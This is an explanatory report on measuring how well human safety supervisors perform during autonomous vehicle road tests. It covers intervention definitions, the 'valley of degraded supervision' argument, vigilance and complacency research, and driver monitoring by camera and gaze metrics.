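# Measuring the effectiveness of human safety supervisors in autonomous vehicle testing

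## What a safety supervisor does during a road test

Before a company sends out a vehicle with nobody at the wheel, it tests that vehicle on public roads with a person in the driver's seat. For most of the trip this person, the safety supervisor, does not drive. The software drives, and the supervisor watches the road and the vehicle and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Companies and regulators also call the supervisor a safety driver, safety operator, test driver or fallback test driver. (Some supervisors sit in the passenger seat or in a remote control room, but the person behind the wheel is the usual case.)

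Safety supervisors are there to catch the unfinished software's mistakes before they hurt anyone, including other road users who never agreed to take part in the test. A company that runs these tests needs to know how well its supervisors do their job, and to measure that, it must first define what the job involves.

### Test vehicles and finished vehicles

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes without continuous human input. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, gives the usual formal definition. It requires the system to be capable of the whole "dynamic driving task", which includes controlling speed and direction, watching for other road users, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

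SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. A Level 3 system drives but may prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi confined to one city, drives within set limits of place, weather and road type, and stops safely on its own if something breaks. A Level 5 system does the same without those limits.

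These levels describe what the designers intend. According to SAE International, a system meant for Level 4 remains Level 4 on a test vehicle, even though a test driver has to supervise it and sometimes intervene. Similarly, under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a person on board who monitors the vehicle does not change its legal category. So the label is no evidence that the vehicle can yet drive without help. If a finished Level 4 taxi loses a computing module, it should switch to a spare or pull over by itself. Nobody has yet established that a test vehicle will do this, so the supervisor has to make up for whatever the system lacks. *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)*, a post written for a podcast, concludes that the question of how safe a test vehicle is concerns mostly the human, and hardly at all the self-driving technology.

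Developers run road tests to find defects and fix them, so errors during a test don't mean it has gone wrong. In 2018, a test vehicle failed to recognise a pedestrian and killed her. *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality* argues that such failures were to be expected and were the reason for having a safety driver.

Developers remove some defects in private before testing on public roads, but private testing doesn't expose all of them. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a 2018 essay, compares the process to teaching a teenager to drive, starting in a parking lot where the teenager soon has nothing more to learn. Test tracks eventually stop presenting new situations, and simulated sensor data doesn't fully match real data. Developers can also replay recordings of human driving through the software, but a replay only shows what the software would have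 done at one instant. Once the software steers differently from the human, the recording no longer matches what would have happened next.

Some places also require supervised testing by law. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for deployment. Each phase is 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026).

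How often a supervisor has to act varies enormously between test programmes. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* mentions one intervention every 13 miles, reportedly, at Uber, and one every 80,000 miles, a figure once given by Google's project, which later became Waymo. Both figures are old, and companies counted interventions differently. At the first rate a supervisor is busy all day, while at the second they may go months without a real event. Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that a case for the safety of a test must account for both the failures the developer expects and how effective human supervisors are in practice against failures of that kind. A figure for supervisor performance means little without knowing how often the system fails, in what ways, and with how much warning.

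### One intervention, in order

In *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group of developers, divides the supervisor's work into anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one. This division is too coarse for measurement because a supervisor can fail at several points within each duty. A made-up case helps to separate these points.

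Suppose a test car is travelling at 30 miles per hour, or about 13 metres per second, on a two-lane one-way street. A delivery van has stopped ahead in the car's lane, and a motorcyclist is coming up in the left lane. On earlier trips the car began to slow about 40 metres before an obstacle like this, but this time it reaches that point without slowing.

**Keeping track.** Well before the 40-metre point, the supervisor has to know where the other traffic is and what the car ought to do next. People tend to forget the second, but a supervisor who doesn't expect the car to slow at that point can't notice that it has failed to. If engineers changed the braking software overnight without telling the supervisor, the supervisor's expectations will be out of date, and they will either react to harmless behaviour or accept dangerous behaviour as normal. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants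 crews to review software changes and known limitations before they set out.

**Noticing.** In this case the only sign of trouble is that the car keeps going at the same speed, with no warning light or alarm. A supervisor can be looking at the van and still not notice that the car hasn't started braking, particularly after hours in which the car did everything right.

**Deciding.** If hard braking takes 7 metres per second off the car's speed every second, the car needs about 13 metres to stop. That leaves 27 metres, or two seconds, between the point where it should have begun to slow and the last point where braking can still stop it in time. In those two seconds the supervisor has to notice the problem, decide to act and move a foot to the pedal, without knowing whether the software has missed the van or is about to brake a little late. The supervisor also has a reason to wait, because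 the company sent the car out to collect data and an early intervention prevents it from seeing what the software would have done. *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* lists this pressure among the difficulties of the job. The typical mistake is to wait a second too long.

The supervisor takes control by braking and gripping the wheel, and the automated system must then disengage. SAE International notes that a Level 4 vehicle may delay handing over control, for instance in a tight curve, until the person's steering shows that they are driving again. That may be sensible in a finished vehicle, but in a test vehicle the delay could defeat the purpose of having a supervisor. California's definition of a test driver requires someone who can take over at any time and respond immediately. A takeover fails if the override does not work, or if the supervisor believes the system is off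 while it is still steering. Such failures can be entirely the machine's fault, so a company that counts every failed takeover against the supervisor will misread its data.

**Avoiding the collision.** The supervisor is now driving the car. If they braked early enough, it stops behind the van. Otherwise, the only way to avoid the van is to swerve left, where the motorcyclist is. A startled supervisor may swerve without looking and turn a low-speed collision with the van into a much worse crash. If the left lane happens to be empty, a safe swerve doesn't show whether the supervisor knew that or was lucky.

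Many test programmes have put a second person in the car. This person mostly watches the software's displays but also looks at the road and can call out a hazard. A second person helps with keeping track and noticing but does little for the last two steps, because only one person has the wheel and pedals unless the company fits a second set.

### Drivers who look like supervisors

During a road test, a safety supervisor watches the automation and is supposed to step in when it goes wrong. The owner of a private car has the same task when using an SAE Level 2 feature, which controls steering and speed together while a human driver remains in charge. Koopman remarks in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the two situations are hard to tell apart in practice. The owner also has to notice problems unaided, because Level 2 features are not required to warn of them.

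Unlike a的 professional safety supervisor, a car's owner is a member of the public who may never have opened the manual. Koopman argues that such a person can manage clear, predictable limitations, such as a feature that ignores traffic lights, but not sudden swerves or surges of speed, which he classes as design defects that no manufacturer should leave to the customer. Prototypes do have such defects, and the supervisor is there partly to handle them. The testing company selects, trains and briefs its supervisors and controls their hours and recordings, so it can measure them in ways that a carmaker cannot easily measure its customers. Because of these differences, figures from ordinary owners apply to professional supervisors only with caution, and vice versa.

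SAE International calls the person in a Level 3 vehicle a "fallback-ready user" and asks for *receptivity* rather than monitoring. It illustrates the difference with a telephone, which someone can hear ringing without having watched it. The Level 3 system monitors the road and its own performance. When it reaches its limits, it issues a request to intervene and is supposed to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. The person must also respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even without a request.

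None of this would help the supervisor in the example. The system issues a request to intervene only when it detects a problem, and software that has failed to register a van will not issue a request because of it. A supervisor who waits for an alert is acting as a Level 3 user would, in a vehicle that hasn't been shown to perform reliably at Level 3.

### What counts as an intervention

An **intervention** is any action the supervisor takes to override the system, whether braking, steering or switching it off. A **disengagement** is a change from automated to manual control, and either the supervisor or the system can start one. The two often happen together. But a system that shuts itself down after a sensor fault has disengaged without an intervention, and a supervisor can intervene without a disengagement if the vehicle stays in automated mode after a touch on the brake.

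Disengagements became the best-known number in the field because California required companies to report them, but what counts as one has never been consistent. The old regulation covered failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium avoids the word because, it says, people use it whenever someone turns the system off, including at the end of a planned test or for a rest break. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, describes the old reporting as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one. The new reporting covers only cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably.

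A **hazardous failure** is an error or omission by the system that would lead to a crash or an unsafe situation if nobody intervened. A **missed intervention** is a hazardous failure to which the supervisor responded too late, wrongly or not at all, whether or not a crash followed. Even a perfect count of disengagements would leave out missed interventions, which are the events that matter most here. *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* calls disengagements "exactly the wrong metric" because the danger lies in the times when the supervisor should have taken over and didn't.

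A missed intervention doesn't have to end in a crash. If the test car runs a stop sign at an empty junction while the supervisor looks on, that is a missed intervention, though there may be no trace of it in any log. If the supervisor in the example brakes so late that the car stops a few inches from the van, that is also a missed intervention. The log will record an intervention, a disengagement and no damage, so a company that reads only its logs could count it as a success.

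Takeovers also differ in what triggers them. A **prompted takeover** follows an alert from the system, while in an **unprompted takeover** the supervisor must notice the problem unaided. Test vehicles produce both, because driving software commonly checks itself and can sound an alarm when it detects something unusual. The two are not interchangeable as evidence, because an unprompted takeover lacks the alert that would cue the supervisor and give an analyst a starting point for measuring response time.

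An operator can collect four kinds of evidence about a supervisor's performance. Attention data, from cameras and other sensors in the cabin, indicate whether the supervisor was in a state to notice a problem. Latency data measure the time from when a hazard could first be noticed to the first effective action on the brake or wheel. Outcome data give the share of hazardous failures that the supervisor handled correctly and in time. Training data, from courses, examinations and staged failures on a closed track, show what the supervisor could do on the day of the test, but the same person may perform differently after six months of uneventful shifts.

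## Why supervision weakens as the automated system improves

Uneventful shifts become more common as the software improves, and people tend to watch a machine less closely when it keeps working. Koopman and Osyk concluded from this that, during part of its development, an automated driving system can become more dangerous to test as it improves. This follows if supervisors get worse quickly enough to outweigh the improvement in the software. Experiments on attention partly support that premise, though most tested ordinary drivers in simulators for an hour or less.

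### What the developer has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For a road test, Koopman and Osyk want the developer to show that:

- the supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time,
- the supervisor manages failures adequately once they happen, and
- the failure profile (how often the system fails, in what ways, and with how much warning) is one that a person can supervise.

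Even an alert and skilled supervisor can be the wrong safeguard. If the software typically fails by swerving into oncoming traffic with half a second's warning, the car will hit something before anyone can grab the wheel. Less obviously, a system can also fail too rarely for a person to supervise it well, so a developer can't satisfy the requirement about the failure profile just by pointing to a low failure rate.

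The requirements also depend on each other. A company may have good evidence that its supervisors were alert last year, when the software made a mistake every day. If the software now makes one mistake a month, that evidence no longer shows that its supervisors are alert, even if they are the same people.

### Failure rate times missed share

Koopman and Osyk treat the vehicle and the supervisor as one combined system. The software produces hazardous failures at some rate, the supervisor deals with most of them, and the rest get through:

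*unmitigated failures per mile = hazardous failures per mile × probability of a missed intervention*

Koopman and Osyk count the product as only one part of the total failure rate. A supervisor can also cause trouble when the software has not failed, for example by swerving away from something it was already handling.

If *L* is the probability that the supervisor acts too late or not at all, and *W* is the probability that a timely response is wrong, then the probability of a missed intervention, or missed share *m*, is

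*m = L + (1 − L) × W*

Suppose a supervisor responds too late to 1% of failures and responds wrongly to 2% of the rest. The supervisor then misses 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or just under 3%, of all failures. Practising emergency manoeuvres on a track can reduce *W*, but even with flawless manoeuvres, this supervisor would still miss the 1% of failures that they noticed too late.

If *m*, the share of failures the supervisor misses, stayed constant, reducing the software's failure rate would reduce the risk of the test by the same proportion. Koopman and Osyk argue that *m* rises as failures become rarer. In that case, the test gets safer only if *m* grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate shrinks. For example, if the software fails a tenth as often but the supervisor misses more than ten times the share of failures, the test becomes less safe.

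### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Osyk divide the range of possible failure rates into five regions, from the worst software to the best:

1. The system fails dangerously all the time, say by trying to leave the road every few seconds. Nobody should test it in public, and the supervisor should end the test and send it back to the developers.
2. The system fails moderately often but works, or errs harmlessly, most of the time. The supervisor expects a failure within seconds or minutes and so stays attentive. The risk lies mainly in whether they can plan and carry out the right response, and in how tired they eventually get.
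3. The system fails infrequently. The supervisor may lose focus and respond late or wrongly, while failures are still common enough to hurt people.
4. The system fails very infrequently and detects nearly all of its own failures. If it warns early enough, even a fairly disengaged person can take over safely. SAE Level 3 vehicles are supposed to work roughly like this.
5. The system essentially never fails. The supervisor is there in case that belief turns out to be wrong, and it's hard to say how anyone would evaluate them.

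The "valley of degraded supervision" is the dangerous stretch in which the system fails infrequently. Curves were drawn for two scenarios, one in which the supervisor's performance holds up fairly well and one in which it doesn't. In the worse scenario, the test vehicle with its supervisor is temporarily less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver.

Koopman and Osyk drew these curves from hypothetical performance data to illustrate the argument. The regions have no numerical boundaries, so a company can't tell from its failure rate whether it has entered the valley.

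Koopman and Osyk think a company should supervise its safety supervisors more strictly as the system goes from failing moderately often to failing infrequently, and should revisit its safety case periodically during the test campaign. As the software matures, the company will be tempted to relax its supervision instead, perhaps by lengthening shifts or taking the second person out of the car. The demands on supervision ease only when the software, unsupervised, is nearly as safe as a human driver.

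The formula counts only hazardous failures, but the supervisor's attention presumably responds to everything odd the vehicle does. A car that brakes jerkily at every junction keeps its supervisor alert. If engineers smooth out the harmless jerks but don't fix the rare dangerous errors, the hazardous failure rate stays the same and the supervisor has less reason to pay attention. The test could become more dangerous without any change in the number the company tracks.

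### An example with invented numbers

Every figure in this table is made up. The missed shares in particular are guesses, chosen to show how the formula behaves.

| System | Hazardous failures | Missed share | Unmitigated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 per 1,000 miles | 0.1% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Improved | 1 per 1,000 miles | 2% | 1 per 50,000 miles |
| Mature | 1 per 100,000 miles | 20% | 1 per 500,000 miles |

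The early system fails once every 100 miles and the supervisor misses 0.1% of those failures, so one failure is missed every 100,000 miles. The improved system fails only once every 1,000 miles, but the supervisor now misses 2% of failures. One failure is therefore missed every 50,000 miles, which makes the improved system twice as dangerous to test. If the company had kept the miss rate below 1%, the improved system would have been safer to test than the early one.

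The mature system is the safest of the three to test, even though its supervisor misses one failure in five. A bad supervisor can do only so much to undermine a good system, because nobody can miss more than 100% of the failures. A supervisor who slept through every shift in the mature vehicle would let through one failure per 100,000 miles, the same rate as the nearly perfect supervisor in the early vehicle. Testing therefore becomes safer again once the system is good enough, but the company has to go through the more dangerous middle stage first.

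The number of unmitigated failures also depends on how far the company drives at each stage. Over a million miles, the early system would produce 10, the improved system 20 and the mature system 2. But developers tend to expand their fleets as the software improves, and over ten million miles the mature system would again produce 20.

If a shift covers 100 miles, the supervisor needs to intervene about once a shift with the early system and about once every ten shifts with the improved one. With the mature system, the average is once every 1,000 shifts, or around four years of full-time work. With so few events, a company can hardly estimate what share of them one supervisor misses.

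### Attention over the length of a drive

The valley exists only if supervisors miss a larger share of failures when failures are rarer. Few experiments vary the failure rate and measure the share of failures missed. Most test only whether people get worse at noticing hazards during a single drive.

Psychologists call this kind of decline the vigilance decrement. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) traces its study to the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth investigated why operators searching for submarines missed faint signals towards the end of their watch. *Underload on the Road*, a review of vigilance in partially automated driving, reports that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes of a task, and that performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. If that holds for test vehicles, a supervisor performs at the lower level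 for nearly the whole shift.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton looked for the same decline in a simulated automated car. Participants watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes while the automation drove. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) puts the drop in detection at 30% between the beginning and the end. Participants also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

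Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a later, larger study by the same researchers, with 60 licensed drivers. The drivers had to tell vehicles that had stopped safely at an intersection from vehicles that stuck out into their lane, and were told that the automation could not detect the dangerous ones. Their accuracy fell by between 7 and 21 percent over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes it was at best about 88 percent, so they were missing hazards before they had time to get bored. Their miss rate was far higher than the 0.1% or 2% in the invented example. But they had to make a difficult visual judgement, and there's no reason to expect a supervisor to miss the same share of other hazards, such as failures to brake for a van.

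Drivers lose more concentration during automated driving than during manual driving, according to Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. Fatigue also differs. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a comparison of well-rested people in which those in a simulated automated car reached medium to high fatigue within 35 minutes, while those who drove manually showed almost none in an hour. When the automated group took over, they were also more likely to only slow down behind a braking car, whereas the manual drivers changed lanes to avoid it.

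*Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator study, found no overall effect of time or automation on how fast people detected hazards. Detection slowed slightly over time under partial automation and stayed about level in manual driving. This difference was in the same direction as in Greenlee's work, but it was small.

It is also unclear what these tasks measure. Cabrall (2016) reviewed experiments on driving vigilance and found little overlap between their tasks and the well-known vigilance decrement, along with major differences between simulator and on-road studies. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, used a detection task on real roads in four production cars, and noted that nobody had yet proved its accuracy for measuring vigilance in that setting. In simulators, drivers have also responded later and made more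 aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after a period of automated driving, and longer periods seem to make these effects worse. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Aftereffects*, used a test track because it was unclear how far such findings hold in real vehicles. The simulator results probably show the direction of these effects correctly but may misstate their size.

Researchers also disagree about why attention declines. *Underload on the Road* holds that attention is more likely to decline during undemanding tasks. Greenlee told the radio station KTTZ that his later work showed the cause to be the task's high demands on attention. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If supervisors stop paying attention because they have too little to do, a company should give them more to do, such as calling out what the vehicle ought to do next. If watching wears them out, extra work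 will wear them out faster, and they need breaks instead.

A supervisor's attention may drop for different reasons early and late in a drive. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* measured event-related potentials, the brain's electrical responses to a stimulus. It found that attention dropped early under automation, apparently because the task seemed easy, and dropped again after prolonged driving regardless of the level of automation. A rest break might help with the later drop, but it wouldn't do much about the early one, which returns as soon as the supervisor resumes work and finds it easy.

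### Rare failures and growing trust

The valley develops over months as the software improves, so a 40-minute experiment can't reproduce it, but two other lines of research come closer.

*Underload on the Road* says that a decline in vigilance is likely when targets are rare and people seldom have to perform the task. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists a low rate of critical events among the conditions studied as possible contributors to that decline. Koopman and Osyk's argument depends on this relation, which has long been part of vigilance research. However, events are far more frequent in the experiments than in a road test. Greenlee's drivers met enough hazards for the researchers to score a ten-minute stretch, whereas the supervisor of the hypothetical improved system would meet one every ten shifts.

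The other line of research concerns automation complacency, or insufficient checking of a system because it has usually worked. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) notes that attention may diminish as drivers gain confidence in the vehicle, and names three contributors: the system seems more reliable, the work seems lighter, and the system seems able to handle difficult situations. A developer that improves its system will bring about all three. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* found that, among 34 participants in a simulated Level 3 car, those with higher trust looked more often and for longer at the displays inside the vehicle. The study shows a correlation between trust and where participants looked, but not that trust built up over months would lead the same person to look away more.

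Some researchers consider the idea of complacency controversial, and *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* reports that it has no agreed definition. Under the survey's working definition, complacency occurs when a person monitoring automation checks it less often than they should and the performance of the whole system visibly suffers as a result. A company applying this definition has to decide beforehand what the supervisor should check and how often. Otherwise it will call supervisors complacent after a crash for the same behavior it calls attentive after an uneventful shift.

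### Looking at the hazard and failing to act

People supervising automation can also fail to act on a hazard they are looking at. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018, *Human Factors*) describes test-track experiments with automation that was highly reliable but not perfect. The researchers told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes of smooth driving, a car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

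These drivers saw the object and apparently expected the car to deal with it. They failed at the deciding step of an intervention, as a professional supervisor also might. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2020), who also studied how drivers respond to conflicts under imperfect automation, wrote that the field still lacked in-depth knowledge of the mechanisms.

*Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants did visual tasks of various lengths, then saw a road scene and pressed a button as soon as they detected a hazard. The time they had spent looking away did not affect how many imminent hazards they detected or how quickly, which at first seems to be evidence against the concern that supervision weakens as automation improves. The researchers concluded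 that an imminent hazard straight ahead captures attention automatically.

The two results are compatible, because Glaser's participants only had to report that a hazard was there, not judge whether the car would handle it. The experiments suggest that people readily notice an obvious obstacle ahead but find it harder to realise that the car won't brake for it. (They may not notice a cyclist approaching from the side or behind, since something outside the field of view can't capture attention.) The better the car's record, the more evidence the supervisor has for expecting it to brake, so this kind of failure should become more common as the software improves. A gaze-tracking camera wouldn't detect the failure, because the supervisor would appear attentive until the collision.

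### What trained supervisors do

The people in most of these experiments were not safety supervisors. The 60 drivers in Greenlee's later study, for example, were university students, according to KTTZ. Selection, training and briefings should make professionals better at the task than these students. But professionals do it for months rather than 40 minutes, with a vehicle they have seen succeed thousands of times, and they have not been told to expect a hazard in the next half-hour.

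The best direct evidence comes from *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025), a study of the eight safety operators of three automated shuttles in Linköping, Sweden. The shuttles ran a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a suburb at about 13 kilometres per hour. The operators were professional bus drivers with four days of special training. The researchers recorded their gaze in May 2021, when the shuttles had been running for over a year.

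The operators wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of an afternoon shift. The researchers had decided in advance which directions an operator needed to check at six places on the route, including bus stops and crossings. This gave them the standard that the definition of complacency requires. The operators almost always looked ahead, but they failed to look left in 21% of the cases where they should have, right in 38%, and to the rear in 58%.

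Sleepiness doesn't explain the missing looks. The operators rated their sleepiness every five minutes on a nine-point scale, and most of them were alert throughout. Within each hour, their ratings rose by about one point in 50 minutes and their blinks got longer, but the ratings were not significantly higher in the last hour of the shift than in the first.

The operators' gaze didn't change much either. At one intersection with a pedestrian crossing, they failed to look to the rear 88% of the time in the first hour and 94% in the last. When they were leaving one of the bus stops, the share fell from 43% to 33%. If vigilance had declined over the afternoon, the last hour would probably have been clearly worse, so the pattern looks more like a settled habit. Ahlström and colleagues suggest that the operators may have come to rely on the shuttle, but also allow that people may be unable to sustain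 attention for long periods. The researchers did not record the same operators in their first weeks on the job, so the study can't show that the habit grew with experience.

Failing to look also doesn't mean that an operator failed to intervene. The glasses recorded where operators pointed their eyes, but didn't capture peripheral vision or show what operators took in. Nothing went wrong during the recorded laps, but people at the site reported that at other times shuttles ran red lights and hit obstacles hard enough to dislodge sensors. Ahlström and colleagues take these reports as a sign that operators sometimes fail to step in.

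The operators also spent time watching a display of what the shuttle had detected around it. This let them see a hard stop coming and slow down gently first. But the display doesn't show hazards that the shuttle has missed, which are the ones it needs a supervisor to catch.

The supervisors in the study were experienced professionals and mostly well rested, yet they skipped more than half of the rearward looks that the researchers considered necessary. This makes it hard to argue that only amateurs have the problem. But the study covered eight people at one site, on a slow vehicle with a fixed route, so it can't establish how supervisors of faster test cars behave.

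### Can a test programme hold attention up?

Developers can reasonably reply that Koopman and Osyk's curve is not inevitable. A company can choose people who are good at watching, train them, keep their shifts short and put a second person in the car. Each of these measures might keep the share of failures that supervisors miss from rising as failures get rarer.

Some companies have built extensive programmes to keep their supervisors alert. Waymo mentions a fatigue management programme for its trained vehicle operators in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) adds that the company uses academic literature and its own studies to schedule shifts and breaks that limit fatigue, and gives other work to people who are too tired to drive that day. Ahlström and colleagues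 write that such programmes also include continued education, guidelines for reporting fatigue, real-time vigilance checks and extra activities that keep the supervisor engaged. They add that there is no quick technical fix for making operators more vigilant and that a company needs the full range of measures.

The Swedish results on sleepiness are encouraging. In a second study, Ahlström and colleagues followed the shuttle operators for two months. Operators had slept less than six hours before 27% of the shifts, but they rated themselves as sleepy around only 1% of shifts. Their employer had handpicked them for good health and dedication, and it gave them sustainable schedules and chances to rest. They also took a break between the two recorded hours, which may be why the later hour was no sleepier than the earlier one. Ahlström and colleagues warn that this is a best-case scenario and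 may not hold if the service expands to a whole city. Still, the study suggests that selection and scheduling can keep supervisors awake.

But the skipped looks came from this same carefully chosen and mostly well-rested group. Rest evidently did not give them the habit of checking behind the vehicle, and shorter shifts probably would not either, since the looks were missing from the first hour onwards. Ahlström and colleagues think ongoing training might help as confidence in the vehicle grows, which is plausible, though they did not test it. Instruction alone may not help much, since drivers in the track experiments by Victor and colleagues crashed after the researchers had explained the system's limits to them. Repeated practice with a car that really does fail to brake might help more, because it would change what the supervisor expects.

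The case for a second person rests mostly on reasoning, since the experiments above all tested people who were watching alone. Suppose a colleague in the hypothetical improved vehicle catches half of what the supervisor misses, and warns the supervisor in time to act. The missed share drops from 2% to 1%, and the improved system is then no more dangerous to test than the early one. However, this assumes that the two people's lapses are unrelated. They watch the car succeed on the same trips and learn to trust it together, so they are likely to stop expecting trouble at the same moments.

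## Measuring whether the supervisor is attentive

Telling supervisors to pay attention doesn't ensure that they do, so a company has to watch them to find out. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, describes a programme from 2012 and 2013, when Waymo was still Google's self-driving project. Employees from outside the project sat behind the wheel of an early system that drove within its lane on freeways. They had two hours of training, were told explicitly that the system was experimental and needed monitoring, and knew that the company was filming them. Some used their phones anyway, and some slept for long stretches. By the end of the programme, every participant had shown clear lapses of attention.

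Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) reports that Waymo concluded early on that it would be safest to build a car that needs no human intervention. But Waymo and its competitors still test such cars with trained people at the wheel, so they need to know whether those people are paying attention.

Companies can't measure attention directly, so they measure things that tend to go with it, such as where the eyes point, how far the eyelids droop, or how quickly someone answers a question. Favaro and colleagues distinguish insufficient attention, as when someone is half asleep, from misdirected attention, as when someone is wide awake but reading a message. Software that looks for drooping eyelids will miss the person reading the message, and a rule about looking away from the road will miss someone who dozes while facing the windscreen.

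### From the camera to the alert

Driver state monitoring uses sensors and software to estimate a person's attention or drowsiness. Most systems start with a camera that faces the driver's seat and records infrared light. Infrared gives a usable picture at night and in patchy sunlight, and often shows the driver's eyes through sunglasses.

The software must then determine which way the head is turned. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* describes one way to do this, in which a program finds the head in the image and marks points on the face, including the outer corners of the eyes and the angles of the jaw. The program then calculates what rotation would line up the same points on a template face with those in the image. Many systems also locate the pupils and combine their positions with the head's rotation to calculate the line of sight.

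Next, the software compares the line of sight with a map of the cabin and assigns it to a region, such as the road ahead, a mirror or the centre console. It then applies a rule to the sequence of regions to decide, for example, whether the supervisor has looked away for too long. Finally, the system alerts the supervisor, writes a log entry, or does both. The alerts that Favaro and colleagues describe combine a tone, a vibration under the seat and a flashing light, and the system may also send live video to people elsewhere who judge how tired the supervisor looks.

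The Sydney system tracked only head direction, not the eyes. Its designers cite evidence that drivers have to turn their heads to see a target properly once it is more than about 15 degrees off to the side. Within that angle, the eyes can move while the head stays still. At 20 metres, 15 degrees covers more than 5 metres to either side, so a system like this can't distinguish a supervisor looking at the lane ahead from one looking at a cyclist by the kerb.

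The Sydney software also sometimes lost track of a person's head when it turned too far. This is a problem because the company wants supervisors to check over their shoulders. Counting the lost frames as inattention would penalise good checks, while discarding them would leave no record that the checks took place.

### Why lane-keeping and speed don't help

Ordinary drivers can be monitored more cheaply, without a camera. Tired and distracted drivers tend to wander within their lane, let their speed drift and correct their steering late, all of which the car can measure. Favaro and colleagues call this indirect monitoring, as opposed to direct monitoring of the face.

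The method fails in a test vehicle because the software does the steering and braking. A smooth line down the middle of the lane shows that the software is working well, and the line would look the same if the supervisor fell asleep.

Lane position and speed become informative again once the supervisor is driving, which can happen by accident. If the car hits a pothole and the supervisor's foot bumps the accelerator, the car may drop out of automated mode. It sounds an alert, but a tired supervisor may not notice, and then nobody is steering. Favaro and colleagues recommend a second alert that depends on factors such as the vehicle's speed and whether the supervisor has touched the controls since the change. It can stay silent in an emergency, where it would only distract a supervisor who is taking over. The second alert is meant for safety, but a company could also count how often it goes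 off to measure attentiveness, because a supervisor who hasn't noticed that they are driving is unlikely to have been paying attention.

### Where the supervisor looks

The simplest gaze measure is **percent road centre**, the share of a person's gaze that falls on a central area of the road ahead over about a minute. A low share suggests visual distraction, or looking at the wrong things. A very high share can suggest cognitive distraction, or thinking about something else.

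Drivers can be distracted even while watching the road. Attentive drivers keep glancing at mirrors, signs and side streets, but when they are thinking about something else, their gaze tends to settle on the middle of the road. A 2010 algorithm described by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates visual distraction from long glances away from the road and from the share of glances at the road centre. It estimates cognitive distraction from how tightly the gaze is concentrated there.

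Both ideas come from research on people who are steering. A supervisor doesn't have to keep the car in its lane, so they can look to the side and behind more often, and on a busy street they should. A careful supervisor who spends 27 seconds of a minute looking at mirrors, crossings and side roads scores only 55%, which might count as visual distraction under a limit meant for ordinary drivers. A company should therefore record its own baseline on the same routes, using supervisors it has independent reasons to consider attentive.

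Percent road centre is also an average, so it can hide a long lapse. A supervisor who watches the road for 45 seconds and then reads a message for 15 seconds scores 75%, the same as one who spends 15 seconds of that minute on brief mirror checks. **Single-glance duration** distinguishes the two by measuring how long each look away from the road lasts. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, counts a look away as long once it reaches three seconds, according to *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) by Seeing Machines, a company that sells monitoring systems. Seeing Machines also says that glances of more than two seconds at things unrelated to driving double the risk of a crash, while long looks at the rear-view mirror seem less risky and may even protect against crashes.

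A three-second threshold is too long for some supervisors. In the example of the test car and the delivery van, the supervisor had only two seconds to start braking. They could look down for 2.9 seconds, miss that whole period and never trigger the rule. A company needs to base its threshold on how much warning supervisors get when its own software fails, and a value taken from consumer cars may be much too long.

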